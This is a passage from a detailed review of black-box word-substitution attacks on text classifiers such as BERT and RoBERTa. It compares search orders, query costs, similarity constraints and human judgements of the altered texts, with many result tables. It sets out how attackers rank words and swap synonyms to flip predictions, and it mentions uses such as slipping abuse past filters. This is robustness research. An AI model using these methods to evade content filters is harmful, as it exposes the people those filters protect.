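Deletion order used less than a quarter of the queries of the full greedy search with embeddings, and about a tenth with HowNet, but it changed about twice as many words. The full search changed fewer words than random order. With embeddings, deletion order achieved 28% of that reduction and PWWS achieved 80%. With HowNet, deletion order achieved 48% and PWWS achieved 88%.

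These extra changes affect the quality of the text. Yoo and colleagues measured perplexity, which is higher for less predictable text, with the language model GPT-2. When substitutes came from word embeddings, perplexity rose by 21.5% with the full greedy search, 47.2% when words were ranked by deletion and 59.1% when they were taken in random order.

PWWS also succeeded more often than deletion order in all 15 combinations of target, dataset and candidates. Its lead was usually between one and six points, but it reached 20 points against BERT on MR with HowNet candidates (73.6% of texts versus 53.6%). Random order succeeded on 48.8%, so knowing which words mattered helped little there without also knowing which had a damaging substitute. The unknown-token score did no better than deletion on these texts, and the two differed by at most 1.6 points across the 15 combinations.

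Yoo and colleagues question the usefulness of PWWS, because it succeeds less often than the full greedy search on average and takes more queries than deletion order. That judgement seems too harsh for long texts. On Yelp, PWWS came fairly close to the full search in the number of words changed, for about a third of the queries. On short texts it is harder to justify, since it often takes more queries than the full search. (The beam, genetic and particle-swarm searches in the same benchmark mostly cost more still.)

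Random order uses the fewest queries because it needs none for ranking, so it can be the better choice when an attacker has only a handful of queries per text. Yoo and colleagues found that deletion order did better at all but the smallest query budgets. They also tried ranking words by their gradients, which requires access to the model. The deletion and unknown-token scores did at least as well in 12 of the 15 combinations, so a black-box attacker loses little by having to rank words through queries.

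### Cheaper ways to rank

Most ranking queries are for words the attack never changes. Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2021), in *A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting*, avoid some of these queries by getting part of the score from another model. They train a network with an attention mechanism, which gives each word a weight, on a different dataset from the target's, such as Yelp when attacking an IMDB classifier. Computing these weights requires no queries to the target.

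They multiply each weight by an estimate of how far the word's best synonym would lower the true label's probability, much as PWWS does. To make this estimate with fewer queries, they group similar altered texts by locality-sensitive hashing, which tends to give similar vectors the same short code, and submit only one text from each group. Across their experiments, this reduced queries by 75% on average and the success rate by less than two percentage points. The average includes comparisons with genetic and swarm attacks, which use especially many queries, so it may overstate the reduction relative to TextFooler and PWWS.

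Ghosh and Rusert (2024), in *BinarySelect to Improve Accessibility of Black-Box Attack Research*, adapt binary search to word selection. BinarySelect removes each half of the text in turn and records how far the true label's probability falls. It then repeats this within the half whose removal caused the larger fall, until one word is left. This takes about $2\log_2 n$ queries for a text of $n$ words, whereas a deletion ranking takes $n$. Each later word takes fewer queries than the first because BinarySelect stores the earlier results. On IMDB, it found its first word in 17 queries on average and its first ten in 57, while the full ranking took 231.

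The search can miss the most important word, because a half with several moderately important words may cause a larger fall than the half containing the top word. In 583 of 1,000 IMDB reviews, the first ten words BinarySelect found didn't include the top word in the deletion ranking. Ten words drawn at random didn't include it in 921 reviews.

Ghosh and Rusert then used both methods in an attack with WordNet synonyms and a limit of 15 changed words. Against BERT on Yelp, BinarySelect reduced the average number of queries from 222 to 150, but accuracy after the attack rose from 47.2% to 52.6%. On IMDB, queries fell from 317 to 173 and accuracy rose from 54.4% to 70.0%. On the shorter AG News texts, BinarySelect saved no queries.

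In *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms*, Belde, Ramkumar and Rusert (2025) varied the limit and kept the rest of the attack the same. They attacked DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on IMDB.

| Words the attack may change | Success, deletion ranking | Success, BinarySelect | Queries, deletion ranking | Queries, BinarySelect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
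| 3 | 18% | 13% | 238 | 48 |
| 5 | 27% | 17% | 247 | 66 |
| 15 | 56% | 37% | 279 | 141 |
| no limit | 99% | 98% | 433 | 504 |

This is the clearest evidence that a limit on changes determines how much the order affects success. The more accurate ranking was 19 points ahead when the attack could change 15 words, but only one point ahead when it could change every word. Without a limit, BinarySelect also lost its advantage in queries. To rank a whole text, it has to test halves, quarters and smaller pieces as well as single words, which takes roughly $2n$ queries instead of $n$.

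Belde and colleagues propose a hybrid that narrows the text to a promising segment and then scores each word in it by deletion. One version starts by choosing a sentence. In their example, the hybrid took 362 queries, about 15% fewer than the 425 taken by the ordinary deletion ranking that most attacks use, but it changed 9% of the words instead of 7%. The savings they report, of up to 25.82%, are larger because they compare the hybrid with BinarySelect, which took 484 queries. PWWS took 1,498 queries on the same task and changed 5% of the words.

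## Experiments that tighten the constraints

Morris and colleagues kept TextFooler's greedy search and changed its rules for acceptable swaps. Their version, TFAdjusted, has three stricter requirements:

- The new word must have a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 to the old one in the counter-fitted embeddings. TextFooler's code accepts 0.5. Expressed as an angle, the limit falls from 60 degrees to about 26.
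- The embeddings of the altered and original texts must have a cosine similarity of at least 0.98, which is an angle of about 11 degrees.
- LanguageTool, an open-source grammar checker, must find no new errors.

Morris and colleagues chose the two thresholds from crowd workers' ratings. Their sentence threshold of 0.98 isn't comparable with TextFooler's own, because they also replaced the Universal Sentence Encoder with a version of BERT fine-tuned to judge sentence similarity.

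With BERT as the target, the success rate fell by more than 70 points on every dataset.

| Dataset | TextFooler | TFAdjusted |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| MR | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MultiNLI | 95.1% | 14.8% |

The two columns come from different conditions. For the three review datasets, the TextFooler figures exactly match those implied by Jin and colleagues' accuracies, so they apparently come from the original experiment, which used its own code and copy of BERT. Morris and colleagues also ran both sets of rules in the same software on MR, where the drop was slightly larger, from 91.1% to 10.6%.

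In that test, TFAdjusted made 27 queries per review on average, compared with 77 under TextFooler's rules. Ranking the words of a 20-word review takes about 20 queries, which leaves about seven for testing substitutes. Many of the failures must therefore have come from a lack of permitted swaps. These failures are weak evidence that BERT would have resisted other reasonable synonyms.

### Looser rules or a better search

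Jin and colleagues presented TextFooler as an improvement on an earlier attack that used a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of altered texts and repeatedly combines and mutates the best ones. They reported success rates of 95.8% for TextFooler and 70.0% for the genetic attack against the entailment model InferSent on SNLI. But the genetic attack used a word-similarity threshold of 0.75 instead of 0.5, so it had fewer words to choose from.

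Morris and colleagues gave both search methods the same rules and attacked BERT on MR:

| Rules | Search | Success rate | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler's | greedy | 91.1% | 18.9% | 77 |
| TextFooler's | genetic | 95.0% | 17.2% | 3,226 |
| TFAdjusted's | greedy | 10.6% | 11.1% | 27 |
| TFAdjusted's | genetic | 12.0% | 11.0% | 4,432 |

The genetic search did better under both sets of constraints, so Morris and colleagues attribute TextFooler's reported lead to its looser constraints. Changing the constraints moved the success rate by more than 80 points, while changing the search moved it by less than four. The greedy search's advantage is efficiency, since the genetic search made 42 times as many queries under the loose constraints and 164 times as many under the strict ones.

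### Removing one rule at a time

To see which of the new rules mattered most, Morris and colleagues removed each of them in turn. These are the success rates against BERT:

| Rule removed | Yelp | IMDB | MR | MultiNLI | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 5.3% | 13.9% | 10.6% | 14.3% | 7.2% |
| grammar check | 5.8% | 15.0% | 11.6% | 15.4% | 9.0% |
| sentence similarity | 22.9% | 45.0% | 28.7% | 44.4% | 31.2% |
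| word similarity | 74.6% | 87.1% | 52.9% | 82.7% | 69.8% |

The word-similarity rule blocked the most attacks. Without it, the success rate on IMDB was slightly higher than the original TextFooler's, even with the sentence-similarity threshold still at 0.98. A few changed words may barely move the embedding of a 215-word review, so even a threshold this high may block few attacks.

The attacks without the sentence rule are the most informative about BERT. Each swap still had to meet the word threshold of 0.9, at which raters agreed on average that one word could replace the other. Even so, the attacks made BERT misclassify 23% to 45% of the texts. BERT is therefore substantially vulnerable even under a fairly strict definition of "synonym" applied one word at a time. Some of the finished texts may still have changed meaning, because small shifts can add up.

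### Meaning that drifts step by step

TextFooler's sentence check was supposed to stop such shifts from adding up, but the released code compares each new text with the previous altered version instead of the original. To measure how much this matters, Hauser and colleagues ran TextFooler on AG News and short Yelp reviews without any sentence check, with the check as released, and with the same threshold applied to the original text. They also tried stricter combinations. The threshold of 0.88 in the table is the cosine of the 29-degree angle that TextFooler's code allows.

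| Minimum word similarity | Minimum sentence similarity | Compared with | Success, AG News | Success, Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | none | – | 88.8% | 91.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | previous version | 85.0% | 90.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | original | 25.0% | 49.2% |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | original | 22.5% | 42.6% |
| 0.7 | 0.90 | original | 11.6% | 25.2% |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | original | 7.5% | 11.1% |

As released, the sentence check lowered the success rate by only four points on AG News and one on Yelp. Comparing with the original text at the same threshold lowered it by a further 60 and 41 points, respectively.

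The change doesn't affect an attack that needs only one swap, which probably explains why the success rate fell less on Yelp than on AG News. When Hauser and colleagues ran the released TextFooler on the two training sets, 26% of the successful examples on Yelp differed from the original by only one or two words, compared with 11% on AG News.

The fourth and fifth rows come close to the attack that Jin and colleagues described, with a word threshold of 0.7 and a comparison with the source text. At the sentence threshold the code applied, which lies between those two rows, the described attack would succeed on roughly 12% to 23% of AG News texts and 25% to 43% of these Yelp reviews, whereas the released attack succeeded on 85% and 90%. Much of TextFooler's success on these datasets therefore depended on constraints looser than those in the paper.

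The constraints were loosest for texts of fewer than 15 words, which the code in TextAttack's *Sentence Encoder Class* exempts from TextFooler's sentence check. An average SNLI hypothesis has eight words, but premise and hypothesis together have about 22, so a typical pair is exempt only if the premise doesn't count towards the length.

The sentence-similarity check had little effect on SNLI. When Jin and colleagues removed it, BERT's accuracy after the attack fell only from 4.0% to 3.6%, and the share of words changed stayed almost the same. They explain that the encoder is less sensitive to changes of meaning in texts of under 20 words. SNLI's very low after-attack accuracy therefore comes from a setting in which only the word-level rules did much filtering.

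Limiting the number of changed words would also restrain drift, but TextFooler has no such limit. According to *Searching for an Effective Defender* (2021), a benchmark of defences, most such attacks lack one, and some replace every word in a sentence. The benchmark limits the size of the candidate sets, but at a level that keeps the attacks' success rates from falling too far. This is sensible for testing defences against strong attacks, but it doesn't help decide which swaps are fair, because the limit is based on the attacks' success.

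Some newer attacks try to control drift directly. *PivotAttack* (2026) still takes candidates from the counter-fitted embeddings, but for each word it picks the candidate that keeps the text most similar to the original rather than the most damaging one. It also limits the share of words changed.

### What similarity scores fail to separate

Raising a threshold improves the swaps only if good ones score higher than bad ones. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, tested this on words that TextFooler had replaced in AG News texts. For each word, they collected synonyms that matched its sense in the sentence, synonyms for its other senses, antonyms, and other forms of the word, such as a verb in a different tense. They measured how well similarity in the counter-fitted embeddings separated the matching synonyms from each of the other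 groups, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

The score was 0.98 for antonyms, as expected from embeddings built to push opposites apart. For synonyms in the wrong sense it was only 0.63. For other forms of the same word it was 0.43, worse than chance, because "recommends" is typically closer to "recommend" than a true synonym is. A higher threshold therefore tends to remove real synonyms before it removes changes of tense or number. TFAdjusted made the swap of "film" for "films" that flipped BERT's prediction.

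Swapping a verb for another of its forms keeps most of the meaning but often breaks the grammar, which LanguageTool was meant to prevent. Chiang and Lee took 1,039 news texts in which LanguageTool found no errors and put an average of 4.37 verbs per text into the wrong form. LanguageTool then reported 0.97 errors per text. They also noticed that TFAdjusted often replaced words with ungrammatical verb forms.

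This casts doubt on Morris and colleagues' finding that TFAdjusted's examples contained no new grammatical errors, compared with errors in 20% to 61% of TextFooler's. They used LanguageTool both to filter the examples and to measure their errors. LanguageTool's weakness may also partly explain why removing the grammar check changed the success rate so little.

Sentence encoders have a similar problem. Chiang and Lee replaced up to ten words per text with random common words, and the average similarity from the Universal Sentence Encoder stayed above roughly 0.80. Antonyms scored about as high as synonyms. Similarity was even higher when they encoded the whole text instead of a window around the changed word, which is consistent with the 0.98 threshold having little effect on long reviews.

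*Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (Herel, Cisneros and Mikolov, 2022) gives an example using the Universal Sentence Encoder. The encoder gave "This movie is so good" a similarity of 0.90 to "This movie is so bad" and 0.89 to "This movie is so tasty", so any threshold that accepts "tasty" also accepts "bad".

### Good swaps that strict rules exclude

A threshold high enough to exclude most bad swaps will also exclude many good ones, because their scores overlap. Hauser and colleagues make this objection to TFAdjusted, though they agree that BERT is much more robust than the original attacks suggest. Morris and colleagues set their thresholds where raters agreed on average that the meaning was the same, so they discard every swap that scores lower, including those that raters accepted.

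A threshold can discard many acceptable swaps when most candidates fall below it. In an invented example, an attack has 1,000 candidate swaps, 100 of them above the threshold. If people would accept 80% of those 100 and 20% of the other 900, the threshold keeps 80 acceptable swaps and discards 180. An attacker needs only one combination that works, so the discarded swaps may include the ones that would have fooled the model.

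Morris and colleagues published the results of running TextFooler and TFAdjusted on ten randomly chosen MR texts. TextFooler succeeded on nine and TFAdjusted on one. In one text where only TextFooler succeeded, it changed "hardly memorable" to "just memorable", which reverses the meaning, so the strict rules correctly blocked it. In another, it changed "a passable date film" to "a presentable date film", and BERT's prediction went from 99.1% negative to 86.6% positive. Many readers would accept that swap, but TFAdjusted found no successful alternative.

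Herel and colleagues provide the best evidence on how much the strict rules discard. They attacked RoBERTa with both TextFooler and TFAdjusted, running each attack with the Universal Sentence Encoder and with their own encoder, which averages the internal representations of seven small classifiers trained on labelled data. Five people then rated up to 100 successful examples per attack for similarity of meaning. In each cell, the first figure is the success rate, and the second is the estimated share of attacked texts for which the attack succeeded and the raters judged that the meaning was kept.

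| Dataset | TextFooler, Universal Sentence Encoder | TextFooler, new encoder | TFAdjusted, new encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 96.4% / 41.5% | 89.0% / 61.4% | 12.6% / 11.8% |
| Yelp | 90.5% / 7.2% | 87.4% / 36.7% | 8.2% / 4.5% |
| Hate speech tweets | 69.1% / 27.0% | 65.6% / 45.9% | 10.8% / 9.8% |
| Offensive tweets | 75.4% / 20.4% | 68.3% / 30.7% | 11.7% / 9.1% |

With the Universal Sentence Encoder, TFAdjusted succeeded on only 0.3% of the film reviews, although TextFooler had found versions that the raters accepted for an estimated 41.5% of them. Part of that gap comes from the encoder. The last two columns use the same encoder, so the difference between them comes mostly from TFAdjusted's stricter word threshold and its grammar check. Those rules removed most of the bad examples, but also about four-fifths of the acceptable ones on film reviews and nearly nine-tenths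 on Yelp.

If the standard is whether raters accept the altered text, TFAdjusted's success rates greatly understate how often an acceptable word swap can fool the model. An altered text that raters accept and that fools RoBERTa shows a weakness even if a stricter attack can't find it.

The raters' standard was lenient, however. Herel and colleagues told them to ignore grammatical inconsistencies and asked whether the two texts had a similar meaning. An average rating of 2.5 on a four-point scale counted as acceptance. Morris and colleagues had warned that people tend to call two texts similar when they share most of their words, even if the meaning differs, and had asked their own raters whether the changes preserved the meaning. The new encoder also had an advantage on the reviews because its seven classifiers included one trained on Yelp and one trained on sentiment in film reviews. The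 61.4% and 36.7% are therefore probably too high for a definition that also requires good grammar and the same meaning. TFAdjusted's rates are probably too low for a definition that accepts replacing "passable" with "presentable".

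## Human judgements and dictionary checks of the swaps

Whether people accept a swap depends heavily on what researchers ask them. One IMDB reviewer called a film "one of the dullest movies" they had ever seen. TextFooler changed "dullest" to "neatest", and a fine-tuned RoBERTa classifier switched its prediction from negative to positive. Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) had people rate the altered review in *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*. They gave it 1.0 out of 5 for sentiment, the most negative score possible, and 4.0 for naturalness, compared with 4.5 for the original.

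The altered review kept its label and read almost as naturally as before, but the sentence with the swap now means the opposite. A text can therefore meet one of the standards used in studies of these attacks and fail another. The studies have variously asked whether readers would give the altered text the same label, whether it has the same meaning, and whether anyone would notice the change.

*Elephant in the Room* (Xu, Zhong and colleagues, 2020) explains why attacks on images rarely change the correct label, while attacks on text can. If an altered picture of a panda looks the same, it is still a picture of a panda, so checking similarity also checks that the label still applies. But a sentence's label can change even when the wording is nearly identical, for instance if "good" becomes "tolerable" in a review.

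### Whether readers give the same label

The creators of both attacks reported that the swaps usually preserve the label. Jin and colleagues tested 100 film-review snippets that TextFooler had altered to fool an LSTM and 100 SNLI sentence pairs altered to fool BERT. Two native English speakers with a university-level education did each rating task. The labels they gave the original and altered versions matched for 92% of the film reviews and 85% of the SNLI pairs. The attack may not have caused all the mismatches, because people also disagree about unaltered texts. Jin and colleagues do not report how often that happens.

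Ren and colleagues did include such a baseline. Six crowd workers classified original texts and the versions PWWS made from them, with 100 originals for each of three networks. On IMDB, the workers' accuracy fell from 98% to 93% for the convolutional network's reviews and from 93% to 88% for the LSTM's. On AG News, it fell from 63.9% to 58.0%, but this is weak evidence about PWWS because the workers struggled with the unaltered texts too. The AG News network still classified 69% of the altered texts correctly, more than the workers did, so most of these texts weren't successful attacks.

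A much larger study found similar results for TextFooler but less favourable ones for PWWS. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) had 378 people judge film and business reviews of up to 50 words. Nine attacks had altered some of the reviews to fool DistilBERT.

| | Original texts | TextFooler | PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers chose the correct sentiment | 88.8% | 85.9% | 74.8% |
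| Readers thought a computer had altered the text | 21.4% | 61.5% | 65.5% |
| Clarity of meaning (1 to 4) | 3.44 | 2.72 | 2.26 |
| Meaning preserved (1 to 4) | – | 2.47 | 2.09 |
| Altered words that readers found when told how many there were | – | 54.7% | 63.7% |

Readers recognised the sentiment of TextFooler's texts about as well as that of the originals, and the three-point difference wasn't statistically significant. For PWWS the difference was 14 points. Ren and colleagues had found a difference of only five points on IMDB, probably because their reviews were much longer. PWWS changed less than 4% of the words in a typical IMDB review, which left readers plenty of other evidence of its sentiment.

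Dyrmishi and colleagues sampled altered texts evenly across bands defined by the share of words changed, up to 40%, so heavily altered texts are more common in their sample than in the attacks' normal output. This shouldn't distort the sentiment figures much, because they found no correlation between the share of words changed and readers' accuracy. But texts with more changes were less clear and aroused more suspicion, so the other figures in the table are probably somewhat worse than they would be for typical attacks.

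### When people write the swaps

Mozes and colleagues tested whether people could find valid word swaps better than the algorithms do by having 43 crowd workers attack RoBERTa by hand. The workers could replace single words in IMDB reviews but not add or delete any, and were told to preserve the meaning and grammar. After each change they saw the classifier's new prediction. The interface also coloured each word by its saliency, the same unknown-token score that PWWS uses.

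The workers fooled the classifier on 48.8% of 170 reviews, while TextFooler fooled it on 99.4%. Other people then rated the sentiment of the successful versions. Only 58% of the human-written ones had kept the original sentiment, compared with 93% of TextFooler's. Multiplying the two rates, the workers produced a misclassified review with the right sentiment about 28% of the time and TextFooler about 92% of the time. (Both figures are approximate, because Mozes and colleagues left out texts with an average rating exactly in the middle of the scale.)

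One plausible explanation is that the workers toned down the sentiment words until the review actually sounded different, whereas TextFooler could try hundreds of versions and find words that misled only the classifier. The two sets of texts were about equally natural. According to LanguageTool, the grammar checker that TFAdjusted uses, TextFooler added errors to 56.5% of reviews and the workers to 34.7%.

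Mozes and colleagues emphasise that people needed far fewer queries than TextFooler, an average of 10.9 per successful review compared with 515. But they didn't count the queries used to compute the saliencies, one per word, or about 215 for an average IMDB review. Including those makes the advantage closer to a factor of two than fifty.

### Whether the text keeps its meaning

Results differ most on meaning. Jin and colleagues asked their judges whether each altered text was similar to the original (scored 1), ambiguous (0.5) or dissimilar (0). The average scores were 0.91 for film reviews and 0.86 for SNLI.

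Morris and colleagues asked crowd workers how far they agreed with the statement "The changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning." The scale ran from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and the software highlighted the characters that differed. Ten workers rated each of 100 successful TextFooler examples per dataset. The overall average was 3.28, close to "not sure", with averages of 3.37 for short film reviews, 3.41 for IMDB and 3.05 for Yelp. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average for short film reviews would be 0.59, far below Jin and colleagues' 0.91 for the same dataset.

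The two sets of film reviews weren't identical, since Morris and colleagues' examples had fooled BERT, which requires slightly more changes than an LSTM. That can't explain much of the gap, and the question put to raters is the more likely cause. Raters asked about similarity give credit for all the shared words, whereas raters asked about highlighted changes have to consider what the changed words mean. One of TextFooler's altered reviews in this study turned "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike".

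The ratings are also noisy. On average, only about five of the ten workers chose the most common of the five answers for a given text. Still, the workers could tell better swaps from worse ones, as they rated texts from the stricter TFAdjusted at 3.94 to 4.18 on average, or about "agree".

Hauser and colleagues had workers rate one swap at a time on a scale from 1 to 7. For each attack, the workers saw 100 word pairs on their own and 100 swaps, each inside an 11-word stretch of text. TextFooler's swaps averaged 3.88 on their own and 3.47 in context. PWWS's swaps averaged 3.83 on their own but only 2.70 in context, as one would expect if many were synonyms for another sense of the word. In context, 24% of TextFooler's swaps and 13% of PWWS's had an average rating above 5 ("somewhat agree").

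In a trial run, many workers misread this question and agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserves the meaning of a sentence. Hauser and colleagues then added an example and a note that the question was about meaning, not about whether both words fit the same context.

### From single swaps to whole texts

Hauser and colleagues used these ratings to estimate how many successful attacks are valid, by which they mean that every swap in the text is acceptable. If $p(i)$ is the share of successful attacks that change exactly $i$ words, $N$ is the largest number of changes and $q$ is the share of swaps that raters accepted, the estimate is

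$$\hat{p}(\text{valid}) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} p(i)\, q^{\,i}.$$

With $q = 0.24$ for TextFooler, a text with one swap has a 24% chance of being valid. The chance is 5.8% with two swaps and 1.4% with three. The average over all lengths is about 4% for TextFooler and slightly less for PWWS.

Nearly all of that 4% comes from the shortest attacks. Texts with only one or two changed words made up 26% of the successful examples from the Yelp training set and 11% of those from AG News. If half of these changed one word and half changed two, they would contribute $0.13 \times 0.24 + 0.13 \times 0.058$, or 3.9 percentage points, on Yelp and 1.6 on AG News. All longer attacks combined could add at most about one more point.

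The formula assumes that the swaps in a text are independent, so whether one is acceptable has no bearing on the others. Hauser and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't true, but argue that the assumption makes their estimate too generous, if anything. One reason, which seems right, is that readers are less likely to accept several changes together than each change alone. The other is that TextFooler picks its last swap for closeness of meaning, so that swap tends to be better than the rest.

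The uneven quality of the swaps can also push the estimate in the other direction. Suppose the last swap is acceptable 40% of the time and every earlier one 20%. In texts with five swaps, the average is 24%, as measured, and the chance that all five are acceptable is $0.4 \times 0.2^4$, or 0.06%, slightly lower than the formula's 0.08%. But in a text with only one swap, that swap is also the last, so the chance is 40% rather than the formula's 24%. With two swaps, it is 8% rather than 5.8%. The short attacks, which supply most of the total, would then contribute 6.2 points on Yelp instead of 3.9.

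Acceptable swaps may also cluster in certain texts, for example because some topics have more words with close synonyms. If swaps were acceptable 48% of the time in half of the texts and never in the other half, the average would still be 24%. Among texts with three swaps, 5.5% would then be valid, four times what the formula gives. In the extreme case, where each text's swaps are either all acceptable or all unacceptable, 24% of texts would be valid however many words the attack changed.

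So 4% could be too low by a factor of two or more, even with the same ratings. It is also an extrapolation, because nobody in this study read a whole altered text. Herel and colleagues' raters did, and they accepted about 43% of TextFooler's successful examples on short film reviews and 8% on Yelp, although they answered a lenient question. Most of TextFooler's successful texts probably change the meaning somewhere, but the share depends on the dataset and on how strict the definition is.

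A similar-sounding figure comes from *Adversarial GLUE* (2021), a benchmark for testing the robustness of language models, which threw out about 90% of its machine-made examples. People rejected only a minority of these, because an automatic filter had first removed 60% to 80% of all the examples for not transferring to other models or for changing too many words. Among the rest, 30% to 40% failed because annotators didn't agree on the label, and 20% to 30% because the label had changed. So roughly half of the examples that people saw failed, because of problems with the label rather than finer points of meaning.

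### Checking the swaps against a dictionary

Chiang and Lee avoided the question of wording by comparing the swaps with WordNet, the database that supplies PWWS's synonyms. In their example, a review reads "I highly recommend it". In WordNet, "recommend" can mean to express a good opinion, with the synonym "commend", or to push for something, with the synonyms "urge" and "advocate". Only "commend" fits the review, but PWWS puts all three in the candidate set.

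They then examined 26,600 swaps from 4,140 texts with which PWWS had fooled BERT on AG News. Only 20.2% of the new words were synonyms for the sense that the original word had in its sentence. Another 75.4% were synonyms for a different sense, and 3.8% were other forms of the same word, such as a different tense. For example, PWWS changed the headline "Company Wins Grant" to "Company profits yield". It also replaced "blood" with "lineage" in a text about a scientist who had analysed a poisoned politician's blood.

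An automatic tool decided which sense each word had. Such tools sometimes pick the wrong sense, and a good synonym then counts as a mismatch. WordNet also draws fine distinctions between senses, so a word listed under a different sense may still fit. Both problems suggest that the 75.4% figure is too high. However, Chiang and Lee point out that a synonym with the right sense can still sound wrong next to the surrounding words. Hauser and colleagues' raters accepted only 13% of PWWS's swaps in context, so the dictionary check doesn't seem to have been too harsh overall.

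TextFooler doesn't use WordNet, so Chiang and Lee looked at where its candidates come from. For each word that TextFooler had replaced in AG News texts, they collected the 30 nearest neighbours in the counter-fitted embeddings. For comparison, they collected 30 suggestions from BERT, once with the original word hidden and once with it visible. These are the average numbers of each kind of word:

| Source of the 30 candidates | Synonyms, right sense | Synonyms, other senses | Other forms of the word | Antonyms | None of these |
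|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-fitted embeddings | 0.22 | 1.01 | 1.55 | 0 | 27.22 |
| BERT, word hidden | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 28.93 |
| BERT, word visible | 0.14 | 0.58 | 1.19 | 0.09 | 27.99 |

The embeddings offer a true synonym for only about one word in five, and about 27 of the 30 candidates have no relation in WordNet to the original word. TextFooler's filters are supposed to remove bad candidates, but many get through. In one news item, TextFooler changed "stricken parent firm" to "bereaved parenting corporations".

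The table exaggerates the problem somewhat, because no source could fill a list of 30 with WordNet synonyms. "Recommend", for example, has only one in the right sense. WordNet also leaves out many looser substitutes readers would accept. Synonyms and other forms of the word make up about 9% of the embedding candidates, but Hauser and colleagues' raters accepted 24% of the swaps TextFooler made in context. TextFooler's filters may explain part of that difference, and WordNet's narrowness probably explains some of the rest.

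### Whether readers notice

Ren and colleagues concluded that people find it hard to notice PWWS's changes. Their workers rated how likely it was that a machine had modified each text, from 1 to 5. In one set of IMDB reviews, the average rose from 1.80 for the original texts to 2.50 for the altered ones. In the other set it rose from 1.70 to 2.08. On AG News it rose from 2.62 to 2.89, so workers gave unaltered news items a higher average rating than altered film reviews.

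TextFooler fared worse in a test with shorter texts and a yes-or-no question. Morris and colleagues mixed original film-review snippets with versions altered by TextFooler and asked workers whether each was real or computer-altered. The workers were right 69.2% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They flagged 57.0% of the altered texts and 18.6% of the originals. Dyrmishi and colleagues found similar rates, 61.5% and 21.4%, even though they used different texts, participants and sampling. In Morris and colleagues' study, the workers' accuracy fell to 58.8% for TFAdjusted's texts.

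At these rates, people would be poor at catching attacks in practice. Half the texts in Morris and colleagues' test were altered, and 75.4% of the texts that workers flagged were among them. If only 100 of 10,000 reviews were altered, the same workers would flag 57 of those but also 1,841 of the 9,900 genuine ones, so only 3% of the flagged reviews would be altered. The participants also knew that a computer might have altered the texts. Ordinary readers, who don't know this, would presumably attribute many odd words to careless writing.

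Readers seem to suspect altered texts mainly because the texts make little sense. Dyrmishi and colleagues found that readers suspected 86.8% of the altered texts they rated least clear but only 25.5% of those they rated clearest, not far above the rate for originals.

Grammatical errors are easier to see when the original and altered texts are side by side. Jin and colleagues asked judges to rate a shuffled mix of both, and the judges gave TextFooler's film reviews 4.01 out of 5 for grammar, compared with 4.22 for the originals. Dyrmishi and colleagues showed participants each original next to its altered version, and the participants reported new errors in 50.5% of TextFooler's texts. Readers normally see only one version, so the side-by-side comparison is a stricter test than an attacker would face.

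### When a near-synonym changes the right answer

A text usually keeps its sentiment label when some of its meaning changes, but an entailment label changes more easily. In Jin and colleagues' example of the running kid, replacing "kid" with "girl" in the hypothesis turns an entailment into a neutral pair, because "girl" is narrower than "kid" and the kid in the premise may not be a girl.

Replacing a word in an entailed hypothesis with a broader one, such as "person", normally preserves the entailment, but a broader word in a contradictory hypothesis can remove the contradiction. If the premise is that a child is eating an apple, the hypothesis that the child is eating a pear contradicts it, but changing "pear" to "fruit" makes the hypothesis true. TextFooler's similarity scores can't distinguish broader replacements from narrower ones, because the cosine similarity of "kid" and "girl" is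 the same whichever comes first.

Changed labels alone are unlikely to explain BERT's drop in accuracy on SNLI. TextFooler changed 854 of BERT's 894 correct answers, leaving an accuracy of 4.0%. Jin and colleagues' judges gave the altered version a different label in 15% of cases. If the correct answer really changed in all of those cases, about 128 of the 854 successes would be invalid, and discarding them would raise BERT's accuracy under attack to only about 17%. This estimate relies on two judges and 100 pairs.

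A swap can preserve a passage's meaning and still change its correct label. Morris and colleagues imagine a classifier that sorts passages into Modern and Early Modern English, where changing "why" to "wherefore" may move a passage into the other category.

### Which standard an attacker needs

Some attackers only need human readers to give the altered text the same label as the original. Someone trying to get abuse past a filter doesn't need to preserve the exact insult, as long as the target still finds the message abusive, and odd wording matters little. But if the swaps make the message harmless, the attack has failed even if the filter lets it through. Dyrmishi and colleagues make this point about hate speech that readers no longer recognise as hateful.

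Other attackers have stricter requirements. A phishing email has to convey a particular request and look as if a person wrote it, so awkward vocabulary can ruin it. A plagiarist evading detection needs a paper that is still grammatical. Morris and colleagues also describe people who download a pirated document knowing that someone has altered it to get it past a filter, and who don't mind as long as the content is intact.

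Like senders of abuse, researchers who use the attacks to show that a classifier makes mistakes don't need the altered text to keep its original meaning. They only need to know its correct label. TextFooler does fairly well by this standard on sentiment, where 86% to 93% of its texts kept their label in the three studies that measured this. To show that the classifier fails on synonyms, researchers also need the meaning to survive, and the evidence for that is much weaker. RoBERTa made a real error when it classified the plainly hostile review containing "neatest" as positive, but this doesn't show that it fails on synonyms, because "neatest" is not a synonym for "dullest".

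## Why the swaps changed the prediction: word statistics and retraining

A classifier may rely so heavily on a few cue words that replacing one or two changes its prediction. The substitutes may also contribute, if they are rare in the labelled training texts or appear mostly in texts with a different label. More than one of these explanations can be true at once. Researchers have tested them by counting words in the training data and by retraining classifiers on altered texts to see whether the attacks stop working.

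### Rare words and words from other classes

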